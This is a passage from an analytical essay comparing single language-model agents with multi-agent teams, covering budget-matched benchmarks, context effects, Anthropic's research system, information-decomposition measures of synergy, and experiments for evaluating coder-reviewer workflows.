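At allowances of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average score. At 10,000 tokens, three of the teams nearly matched it but used far more of their allowance. On MuSiQue, Qwen averaged 1,462 thinking tokens as a single agent, 4,465 in debate and 6,230 as an ensemble, and the single agent still scored highest of the three. The near-tie in the last row therefore favors the single agent more than the scores alone suggest.

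Most of the teams outscored the single agent at 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning. Much of that lead came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not keep to the budget. On FRAMES it scored 65.4 percent as a sequential team and 36.8 percent alone, but Google's interface reported an average of 281 thinking tokens for the team and 84 for the single agent. Google treats the setting as a guide rather than a hard limit. On the two open models, which stayed within the limit, debate led by about two points instead of eight. The budget also covers only thinking, so team members may have done some uncounted reasoning in the text they wrote for each other.

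The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the number of agents. Tran and Kiela also tested the single agent with a short instruction to look for ambiguities and compare at least two interpretations before answering. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 41.9 to 45.5 percent. Debate scored 47.0 percent, clearly ahead of the ordinary single agent but within the margin of error of the instructed one. The same instruction lowered Qwen's accuracy from 27.1 to 24.8 percent, so giving every model the same prompt may not be fair.

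The single agent and the sequential team also succeeded on partly different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, there were 124 MuSiQue questions that only the single agent answered correctly and 72 that only the team did. In its reasoning, the team mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This wider search sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent never considered, but more often the team drifted from the question.

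To test the effect of poor context, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen's own reasoning just before it wrote its answer, and left the question intact. They call this "context degradation". When they replaced 30 percent of the reasoning with random tokens, the single agent scored 24.3 percent and the sequential team 21.7. At 70 percent, the team led by 22.5 percent to 20.0. The team also led slightly, by 23.1 percent to 22.0, when they masked 70 percent of the words. The single agent stayed ahead when they deleted 70 percent of the words or inserted up to 30 irrelevant sentences.

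These tests support the prediction that a team can win when one agent's reasoning becomes unreliable. They are weaker evidence about long documents, where the text is intact but the model overlooks parts of it. The setup may also have favored the team, because the damage affected each worker's private reasoning but apparently not the results it passed on.

The main result doesn't seem to depend on one generation of models. With no limit on thinking, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1 percent on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9 percent as a sequential team. But all the questions were text with short answers, and the agents had no tools, so team members couldn't bring in different facts.

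### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues, who count simple parallel copies as agents, compared one agent with teams on tasks that involve tools. The 2026 version of their study covers 260 configurations, which combine five designs with up to nine models and six benchmarks. The designs are a single agent; independent agents, which never communicate; a centralized team, in which an orchestrator assigns and checks the work; a decentralized team, whose members debate; and a hybrid of the centralized and decentralized teams. The table gives changes relative to the single agent, so +80.8 percent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent of tasks.

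| Benchmark | One agent | Highest reported change | Lowest reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
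| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change was −0.3 percent, but hardly any of these tasks changed by close to that amount. Judging from the logs, the extremes may differ because of how usefully the work could be divided among agents. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did the necessary work. In financial research, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations, so the orchestrator had separate findings to combine.

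Kim and colleagues say they gave every design the same total number of tokens, but their other figures are hard to reconcile with that. The single agent could take at most ten steps, while three debaters could each take three steps per round for three rounds, or 27 in total. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns, and the teams averaged between 11.4 and 44.3. The single agent and the hybrid team had similar average success rates (46.6 and 45.2 percent), but the single agent had about five times as many successes per token, so the hybrid team must have used nearly five times as many tokens.

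This makes the teams' losses more convincing than their gains. In PlanCraft, teams did much worse even though they appear to have had more computation. In financial research, a single agent with 27 steps might also have found more of the relevant filings. The single agent tested usually stopped before its limit of ten steps, so extra steps might not have helped on every task. Still, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it.

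Kim and colleagues also report "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams, and explain the difference by the orchestrator's checks. These factors estimate, from tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. On average, independent agents failed 63.0 percent of tasks and single agents 53.4 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification factor had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

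Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well a given system would do. In cross-validation, it explained 37.3 percent of the variation in performance on configurations they had left out. A much simpler model that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0 percent, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

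The full model did better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87 percent of the configurations left out, but those came from the same benchmarks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three, but that team did not do best with any of them.

Their most reliable finding is that teams help less when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This may be partly arithmetic, since an agent that succeeds 63 percent of the time can't improve by 80 percent. Workbench is an exception, where debating agents gained slightly even though the single agent's success rate was already high. Each configuration ran on only 20 tasks for the two software benchmarks, so any one score has a margin of error of about 20 points.

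A smaller experiment mixed stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus. Compared with teams made up only of the stronger model, mixed teams with an orchestrator averaged 12.6 points lower, and mixed groups of debaters averaged 2.0 points higher. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the debaters' gain to the stronger member.

### When a fresh context pays for the handoff

Anchan and Sen offer an explanation of why splitting a job among agents can fail on short tasks and succeed on long ones, even when the agents are copies of one model and the budgets are equal. An agent working through a long task keeps everything it has read and written in its context, and tends to make more mistakes as this text grows. A new agent starts with a short summary, so it makes fewer mistakes per step, but the summary may leave something out.

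Their running example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The task description takes up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. If ε is the chance of failing at a step, they define the loss as g = −log(1 − ε), which turns a product of success rates into a sum. They assume

g = 0.002 + 0.000005 × (tokens in context),

and a further loss of 0.02 whenever one agent hands over to the next with a 300-token summary. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. They give the following chances of completing the whole ledger without an error:

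| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 16% |

With six transactions, the single handoff adds slightly more risk of error than it removes. With 100, the single agent almost certainly makes an error somewhere, because its chance of error reaches 19 percent per step by the end. If context had no effect on errors, handoffs would only add risk, and the single agent would always do better, as in Tran and Kiela's theorem.

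Anchan and Sen ran a real version of the ledger task with one model. They measured how fast errors grew with context and how much each handoff reduced performance, and calculated that splitting the task among agents should start to outperform a single agent at about ten steps. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the measured success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions. They did not test fewer than 20 steps, so the ten-step threshold remains a prediction. They also cite a more extreme case, in which Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step puzzle without an error by giving each step to agents that saw only the information they needed for it, and taking a vote at every step.

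These results show that fresh contexts help, but a single agent can have them too. A program can have the agent summarize its progress, then clear the history and let the agent continue from the summary. Anchan and Sen describe one such method as "decomposition without a second agent". When a team beats a single agent on a long task, researchers should therefore also compare the team with a single agent that can clear its context.

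### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a team of agents that, according to the company, outperforms a single agent mainly because it uses more tokens. A lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, which search in parallel with separate contexts and return their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test. The company gives only the relative gain, so the score could have risen from 10 to 19 percent or from 50 to 95.

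One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the search among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches slowly, one at a time, and failed. The work is easy to divide because finding one company's board doesn't depend on finding another's. Stronger models can't explain the team's result, since the subagents used a weaker model than the single agent.

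But the team used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Epoch AI calculates from this that the team used 3.75 times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance, and Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens". The correlation doesn't prove that a single agent would have matched the team with the same number of tokens, and Anthropic doesn't report that comparison.

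The company also advises against using teams when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work, and it gave most coding as an example at the time. Its early system started 50 subagents for simple questions. In another case, three subagents received a vague request to research the semiconductor shortage. One investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while the other two both researched the supply chains of 2025, so the extra tokens used on the duplicate search added nothing.

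### When spending more is a fair advantage

A matched budget is the right test of whether the exchange between agents adds anything, but it can be wrong for a customer, who may be glad to pay for more computation if it improves the results. A single agent often cannot use the extra computation to do better. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, raising its thinking budget from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens improved average accuracy only from 41.8 to 42.6 percent, and the models left much of the larger budget unused. The ensemble gained almost nine points over the same range, although on those short questions it only caught up with the single agent.

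On longer tasks, extra contexts can let a system keep improving after a single agent would stop. Epoch AI argues that a team like Anthropic's has an advantage because it can use more tokens than a single context could handle well. Some jobs don't fit in one context at all. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off its context after 200,000 tokens. Comparing such a team with a single agent at equal tokens would be uninformative if the single agent had to drop half of what it had read from its context.

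Using many agents can also be worth the extra money when it saves time. Anthropic says that running subagents and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent for complex questions. A user who needs an answer in ten minutes may have no use for a single agent that takes an hour and a half, even at a quarter of the price. But in the earlier comparison of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, parallel coding agents usually took longer than one agent. Separate contexts can also save memory. If one agent does five unrelated subtasks in a row, the server still holds the stored computations for the first four while the agent works on the fifth.

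In each of these cases, the fair comparison is between the best systems that fit the real constraint, whether that is a price, a deadline or the cost of a patient's tests. The comparison should include cheaper options, such as a newer model. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. It should also include separate attempts by one agent and carefully designed divisions of work. According to Anchan and Sen, Jwalapuram and colleagues found that several samples from one agent beat six automatically designed teams in almost every setting they tested, often for less than a tenth of the cost. On one task with a large amount of context, however, an expert-designed division of work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

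For Anthropic's research system, the most useful additional comparison would be with a single Opus 4 agent that clears its context between companies and keeps searching until it has used as many tokens as the team. If this agent found the same board members but took several hours longer, the team's advantage would be speed. If it still missed many of them, dividing the search would have improved the results as well as the speed.

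## Measuring whether a group does more than its members

Even if Anthropic's team of research agents beat a single agent that used as many tokens, the score wouldn't show that the team's members had coordinated. Five copies of an agent can beat one copy by answering separately and voting. Agents can also adjust to one another and still fail. To detect coordination, researchers have to check whether the agents' actions together carry information that no single agent's actions carry. Information theory offers a way to measure this, which would also address La Malfa and colleagues' complaint that papers claim emergent behavior without defining a measure of it.

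### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information, the quantity I in Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. In symbols,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y beforehand and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing X. Suppose half of all code submissions contain a bug, and a reviewer judges both good and faulty code correctly 90 percent of the time. The verdict then carries about 0.53 bits about whether there is a bug.

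With two reviewers, the total doesn't show how the information is divided between them. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split it into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together.

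The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or, a function of two bits that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Suppose Ann sees one fair coin and Ben sees another, and the question is whether the coins differ. If Ann sees heads, the chance that they differ is still 50 percent, because Ben's coin could have landed either way. The same holds for Ben, so each coin alone gives zero bits about the answer, while the two together give one bit, all of it synergistic. The agents who knew which connector a customer had ordered and which had arrived were in this position. If Ann and Ben instead see the same coin and the question is how it landed, each can answer alone, and the second report adds nothing.

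| What the two see | Question | Ann alone | Ben alone | Together | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate coins | Do they differ? | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit synergistic |
| The same coin | How did it land? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit redundant |
| Two separate coins | How did each land? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit unique to each |

Subtracting the two individual amounts from the joint amount gives synergy minus redundancy, which is 1 for the first row and −1 for the second. Synergy and redundancy can cancel out in this subtraction. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, combine the first two rows into one system with one bit of synergy and one bit of redundancy, and the subtraction gives zero.

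### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Otherwise the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. Each agent has private state (its own record of guesses), but all ten share the same weights, goal and controlling party.

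Copies that think alike do badly at this game. Suppose the target is 87 and all ten agents guess 9, totaling 90. They hear "too high" and all switch to 8, totaling 80, then hear "too low" and all go back to 9. To reach 87, three agents would have to guess 8 while the other seven guessed 9, and they have no way to arrange that.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, a plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

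Three measures, adapted partly from *Reconciling emergences* (2020), look for structure in the guesses:

- The pair test takes two agents' current guesses and calculates how much synergistic information they carry about the same two agents' next guesses. A group's score is the median over all pairs.
- The whole-group test asks whether the group's error, the total minus the target, predicts the next error better than the members' guesses do. With V for the error and Xₖ for agent k's guess, the score is I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).
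- The triplet test measures how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and how much the third agent adds to the best pair.

Before calculating these, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into a high and a low bin. A separate test checked whether particular agents consistently guessed higher or lower than the rest.

Random data can produce positive scores, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own record. One shuffle swapped guesses among agents within each round, which destroys any lasting roles. The other rearranged short blocks of rounds for all agents at once, which disrupts the order of events.

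### Shared direction and different roles

On the pair test, 32 percent of groups scored significantly above their shuffled versions. On the whole-group test, only about 3.5 percent did, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. Pooling all the groups still gave a highly significant result, and the typical score was above zero in every condition after correction for bias. The whole-group test therefore shows a small shift across hundreds of groups but provides little evidence about any one group.

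Agents whose prompts gave them personas differed more consistently from one another than plain agents did, and agents also told to think about the others differed most. In this last condition alone, three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error better than the shuffled data did. But adding the third agent's guesses to those of the best pair barely improved the prediction, so Riedl attributes the groups' stability to agreement between pairs.

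Yet the three conditions did not differ significantly in success rate. Across all groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both tended to succeed more often. Riedl's explanation is that redundancy reflects a shared direction and synergy reflects complementary behavior. In the example with the target of 87, all agents have to respond to the same error, but they can't all respond in the same way.

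This is a plausible account of the game, but Riedl randomized the prompts, not the amount of synergy, so the link between synergy and success is a correlation. In a further analysis, the third prompt raised success by an estimated 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, though the margin of error just reached zero.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed, while the other three showed signs of synergy on most tests. Compared with personas alone, telling agents to think about others lowered the success rate from 75 to 71 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 71 to 58 percent for Qwen3 and from 14 to 5.5 percent for Llama 8B, but raised it from 59 to 61 percent for Llama 70B. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because they did not account for changes in the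 others' guesses.

### Bins, baselines and short games

The result of the pair test depends on how the researcher prepares the data. Riedl tried three bins instead of two, and two ways of removing patterns that can arise without coordination. The first subtracts each agent's steady trend over time, and the second subtracts the behavior of simple simulated agents that each respond to the feedback with binary search. The table gives p-values, and those below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of synergy.

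| Preparation of the data | Plain | Personas | Personas, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins, trend removed | Significant | Significant | 0.099 |
| Three bins, trend removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Three bins, simulated agents' behavior removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The last two rows support opposite conclusions about which groups had synergy. Riedl prefers the result in the last row because it excludes what agents would do if each followed the feedback independently, and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That preference is reasonable, but a p-value of 0.025 is modest support after so many tests.

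The measurement is difficult partly because the games are short. With two bins, a pair of agents has four possible combinations of current guesses and four of next guesses, which makes 16 cells to fill. With three bins there are 81. To analyze success, Riedl used only the first ten rounds, because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns. Ten rounds contain nine steps from one round to the next, so at least seven of the 16 cells must be empty.

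Information measures estimated from sparse data are usually too high. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) describes a simulation in which estimates from 40 trials averaged above zero when the true mutual information was zero. Synergy is especially prone to this bias because it is calculated by subtracting other estimates. In brain data analyzed in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026), correcting for the bias cut average synergy from about 73 bits to 24. Riedl also applied corrections, but these can't make up for missing observations. A company that wanted to test its own agents this way would need many repeated interactions under the same conditions, which a single coding job doesn't provide.

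Shared feedback could also produce a positive score. When the total is too high, all ten agents are told, and most of them lower their guesses. The group's error can then predict the next error better than any one agent's guess does, even if no agent considers the others. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) acknowledges that mutual information alone cannot distinguish direct interaction from a common input. Removing the simulated agents' behavior lowered the median whole-group score from 0.187 to 0.110, still significantly above zero. But those agents follow a fixed rule, so noisy agents that respond to the feedback separately would be a stronger control.

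### Nineteen definitions of redundancy

Researchers can calculate three quantities from the data: what each of the two sources reveals alone and what both reveal together. The decomposition has four parts, so they need to define one, usually redundancy, to work out the rest. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. More research may not produce a definition with every desirable property. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that three natural requirements conflict: no part is negative, information about a two-part target adds up in the usual way, and relabeling outcomes changes nothing.

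The choice of redundancy definition matters for Riedl's pair test, which uses Williams and Beer's original one. For each possible outcome, it takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about it, then averages over outcomes. In the last row of the coin table, Ann and Ben each give one bit about every outcome, so the definition counts one bit as redundant, even though they know about different coins. That leaves no unique information, so the remaining bit counts as synergy. Griffith and Koch call this result "palpably strange" because the two sources have no connection.

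The pair test has the same structure as that row, because its target is both agents' next guesses. If two agents never affected each other, and each one's current guess, high or low, fully determined its own next guess, the test would still report one bit of synergy between them. Riedl's shuffles wouldn't reliably remove it, because they also disrupt each agent's connection to its own past. The second definition of redundancy that Riedl tried wouldn't remove it either, because it takes the smaller of the two sources' total amounts of information, which is also one bit here. Some of the synergy in the pair test could therefore come from agents' own steady habits.

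The whole-group test avoids this dispute because it uses only mutual information, but it subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. If ten agents all carried the same bit about the group's next error, and the current error carried it too, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9. As *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) explains, the test can therefore miss real synergy, so a negative score is inconclusive.

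### A proposed standard for claims of emergence

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026), Riedl and Rosas argued that researchers should use information decomposition whenever they claim that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. They count behavior as emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They apply this criterion to components inside a model, to groups of agents, and to people working with AI.

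They argue that simpler measures aren't enough because those measures mix synergy with redundancy. They don't insist on a full calculation, which becomes impractical with six or more sources, and suggest that the vocabulary is useful even without one. This is probably the strongest part of their case, because a claim about particular agents, a particular outcome and a particular time step is easier to dispute than a claim that "the team showed emergence".

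The criterion is also very broad and includes cases that many people would call a useful reminder. If an AI's question reminds a person of something they already knew, and the person then answers correctly, Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy by definition, because the knowledge appeared only when the two worked together.

Their reporting checklist is more demanding than the criterion. Researchers should state their choice of parts, target, time step and bins, and explain what their shuffled data preserve. They should first run the whole calculation on simple cases with known answers, including the exclusive-or and the two separate coins. They should also try a second definition of redundancy that can give a different result from the first. Riedl's two definitions give the same result for the separate coins, so researchers should repeat the pair test with a definition that gives zero redundancy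 in that case.

### Synergy between copies

Riedl's groups consisted of copies of one model, all under one researcher's control. If their synergy is real, agents can coordinate without different weights, goals or controlling parties. Riedl and Rosas require some difference between the parts, since perfectly synchronized clones can only repeat one another, but a persona in the prompt can be enough. The parts don't have to be agents, since *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports synergy between attention heads, which are small components inside a single language model.

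Giving agents different weights doesn't guarantee coordination either. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, had groups of 2 to 17 agents play the same game and compared them with human groups. Agents that shared a model sometimes made identical guesses. Mixing models made the guesses more varied but didn't improve performance. When the feedback included the size of the error, mixed groups of four or more averaged the maximum of 15 rounds, while human groups of four to seven averaged 8.7 rounds and larger human groups averaged 11.1.

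Human groups divided the work in a simple way, with some players keeping the same guess. In the largest groups, 19 percent of players did this for an entire game when they knew the size of the error, which left fewer people to coordinate. No language-model agent did this. Maini and colleagues then trained a Qwen model to repeat its guesses more often. Groups whose agents sometimes repeated their guesses often solved more games than groups whose agents nearly always changed them or nearly always repeated them. Counting the agents that keep the same guess provides less information than a full decomposition, but it doesn't require a definition of redundancy, and a developer can do it directly from the log.

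## What an evaluation can show about the architecture

A developer can count repeated guesses because the developer has the log. A customer or a journal's referee often has only a transcript, which can be too little even to tell a team from a single agent. When one model can simulate a workflow exactly, the team and the simulation give every transcript the same probability. By Bayes' rule, reading a transcript t multiplies the odds of architecture A over architecture B by

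P(t | A) / P(t | B),

and here that ratio is always 1. A thousand more transcripts wouldn't help, and neither would clever questions, as long as both systems respond alike to all of them.

This limit does not apply to every design. The proof in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* requires a single model, so a team of different models may write things that one model would not. But an evaluator could recognize the difference only by knowing how each model writes in each role, since a blunt reviewer and a chatty coder could be two models or one model with two prompts. Private state is even harder to detect from outside, because a program that makes every call to one model can also choose what text each call contains.

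### Records that can settle the question

Evaluators need different records to check each property that could make agents independent. To check weights, they need the model identifier and version for every call. To check for separate information, they need the exact context that each role received. To check for private state, they need to inspect the memory stores over several calls and know which agents can read them. Timing records should include when each agent read or changed a shared file as well as when its calls began and ended, because calls can overlap without the agents affecting one another. Permissions and account records show who can rewrite an agent's instructions, open its files or switch it off.

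In Microsoft's workflow, for example, only the text of the calls reveals which role received the other's comments.

Outsiders often can't get these records, and encryption can hide the agents' messages even from a paying developer, as in OpenAI's Multi-agent feature. Even when the records are complete, a role's context shows only what the role could have used, not what affected its answer. To find that out, someone has to change the system and run it again.

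### Seven experiments on the coder and the reviewer

Suppose a developer runs Microsoft's workflow on 200 programming tasks that have hidden tests. The developer records how many faulty drafts the reviewer sends back, how many good drafts it sends back, and how many final functions pass. The developer should first run the unchanged workflow several times to see how much the scores vary by chance.

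The developer could first merge all contexts, so that the reviewer also reads the coder's role prompt and thoughts. If the reviewer catches as many faults as before, the separate context didn't help on these tasks. That wouldn't show that the original system had only one agent, since different designs can score the same. If the reviewer catches fewer, the coder's reasoning may have persuaded it, or the longer text may have distracted it. Merging might also make the draft appear as the model's own earlier turn, which made models too generous in Khullar and colleagues' experiment. The developer could test for distraction by adding an unrelated passage of the same length, and for the effect of the earlier turn by keeping the draft in a user message.

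The opposite change is to isolate the contexts, so that each role receives only its instructions, the task and the latest piece of work. The reviewer then no longer sees its first review when it judges the revision. If it starts approving functions that still have the fault it identified earlier, the old review was useful as a memory. This result doesn't show whether that memory had to be private, because the coder could also read it in the original workflow.

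Replacing every role with one neutral prompt tests whether the roles matter, but a careless version removes too much. If the new prompt didn't ask for a verdict, for example, the orchestrator might never find the word that stops the loop. A better version keeps the review criteria and the format and deletes only the sentences about being a coder or a code reviewer. If the scores stay the same, those sentences had no measurable effect, and the remaining instructions may explain the scores. The test of MAI-DxO's five doctors lacked this control.

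Swapping the reviewer's model is easy to misread, because the new model may simply be better at reviewing. The developer needs all four combinations of coder and reviewer. These invented figures give the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer catches:

| | Model A reviews | Model B reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Model A writes the code | 60% | 80% |
| Model B writes the code | 65% | 75% |

Of the 20-point gain in the top row, 15 points come from B being the better reviewer, since it catches 15 points more than A on average, whoever wrote the code. The other five come from using a different model as reviewer, since reviewers catch an average of 72.5 percent of the other model's faults and 67.5 percent of their own model's. A developer who tried only the top row might credit the whole gain to a second opinion. Even the five-point difference wouldn't show that the two models' errors are unrelated.

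The developer can test whether the content of the review matters by deleting it and just asking the coder to revise, or by replacing it with a review of some other function. Microsoft's reviewer asked for a check on the input. If the coder adds the check without reading the review, a second attempt was enough. If only the right review helps, the review had an effect, although a note in the coder's own context might have worked as well. Both versions of the test are necessary because a mismatched review can do harm by sending the coder after faults that don't exist. A lower score with mismatched reviews therefore doesn't prove that the correct reviews were useful.

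Hiding a fact from one agent gives the clearest evidence of whether the agents have separate information. The program could tell only the reviewer that the function must return −7 for an empty list, which the coder is very unlikely to guess. If the first draft returns −7, the fact has leaked into the coder's context. If −7 appears only after the review, the coder got it from the review. If it never appears, the text of the review shows whether the reviewer failed to mention it or the coder ignored it. A first draft without −7 is weaker evidence of separation, since the coder could have had the fact and overlooked it. Even a perfect result shows only that two calls received different text, which can happen with a single model.

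The last change lets the reviewer start while the coder is editing a shared file. In the original workflow, a ten-second delay in the coder's calls only makes the job finish later. When the agents run concurrently, the same delay can change which version the reviewer reads, so the reviewer may approve code that the coder has since replaced. Timing matters if the delay changes the results, but if it doesn't, the developer should check the log before calling the design safe, because the agents may never have used the file at the same time. Two copies of the same model can conflict over a file like this, so a conflict doesn't show that the agents have different weights or goals.

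### What traces of failed runs add

These experiments measure average effects. A trace, the full record of one run's messages, calls and tool results, can show where that run went wrong. Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in a taxonomy called MAST. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the taxonomy's three groups as system-design issues, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the result.

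That paper applies the taxonomy to teams that estimate probabilities. In one case, the agents criticized one another until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, a pipeline produced a confident estimate even though its later stages didn't check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. The first failure calls for protecting dissent and the second for a better check, but no one could have told the two failures apart from the final numbers alone. A third case, in which agents settled on a midpoint, didn't fit any single type cleanly.

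Judging the cause of a failure from the final answer is unreliable, even when the correct answer is known. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three judge models the same team response and answer key, and they could still disagree about the detailed cause of a failure. Faulty runs also often finished without an error message.

Some apparent failures of teamwork are actually formatting errors. AgentVerse, an older framework, begins by having a model recruit a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. In an unusually bad case with Qwen-2.5-14B, *MASLab* (2025) found that 57 percent of the framework's failures on the MATH benchmark were format errors, which left the system with no final answer. These errors lower the team's score even though the agents may never have had a chance to work together.

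*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses MAST to classify "controller failures" in agents' traces. The category for misalignment between agents includes restarting a conversation inappropriately, going ahead despite an ambiguity, and drifting from the assigned task, all of which an agent working alone can do. La Malfa and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues' figure that 37 percent of failures came from misalignment or poor coordination, but this can't be read as the share of failures that only a team could have had.

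Another type in the group, ignoring another agent's input, does seem to require a second agent. But if Microsoft's coder ignored the review, the same model would have overlooked part of its own context. The developer could test which description fits better by presenting the same comment as another agent's message, as the user's request and as the coder's own note. If the coder overlooks it equally often in all three cases, "failure to use the context" is more accurate. If the coder overlooks it mainly when another agent appears to have written it, the taxonomy's label is justified.

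A label can also be partly circular, because someone who already knows that a run failed will easily find a check that should have caught the fault. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports incorrect verification in 66 percent of failed traces and 14 percent of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94 and 50 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. The gap is a good reason to look at the checks first, but incorrect verification doesn't by itself explain why a run failed, since half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs had it too.

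### The Virtual Lab's models, contexts and people

*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, which Swanson, Wu and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2025, reports an unusually concrete result for a team of role-playing agents. The Virtual Lab designed 92 nanobodies, which are small fragments of antibodies, and laboratory tests found that two bound better to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. How much of this result can be attributed to a team of agents depends on what software ran, what input each role received and what the human researchers did.

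All the agents seem to have run on the same weights. Freethink's *Inside the “Virtual Lab” where AIs and humans collaborate*, an article on the 2024 preprint, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the Principal Investigator, who leads the project, and the Scientific Critic. The Principal Investigator chose an immunologist, a machine learning specialist and a computational biologist as colleagues, and wrote their role prompts in the same form as its own. The agents shared at least one gap in their knowledge. They recommended AlphaFold-Multimer, a program that predicts how proteins fit together, instead of the newer AlphaFold 3, which came out after GPT-4o's training data ended. The critic had the same gap in its training, however strict its prompt made it.

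The agents' contexts overlapped heavily. *The Virtual Lab*, a tutorial by Hu, Ren and colleagues (2025), reproduces shortened prompts in which each speaker receives the meeting's chat history and an instruction, such as to give its thoughts on round two of five. The agents take turns, with the scientists responding, the critic objecting, and the Principal Investigator summing up and asking new questions. Later meetings start with summaries of earlier decisions. In individual meetings, one scientist works with the critic, so the others don't follow the exchange as it happens. The tutorial doesn't describe any agent keeping lasting notes that the others can't see.

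By the criteria used earlier, this is a homogeneous workflow. It has some separation of information between meetings, but little or no private state and no separate timing within a meeting. Several meetings can run in parallel, but the agents in one don't respond to those in another. One program calling one model could reproduce the workflow, and the software works in roughly that way.

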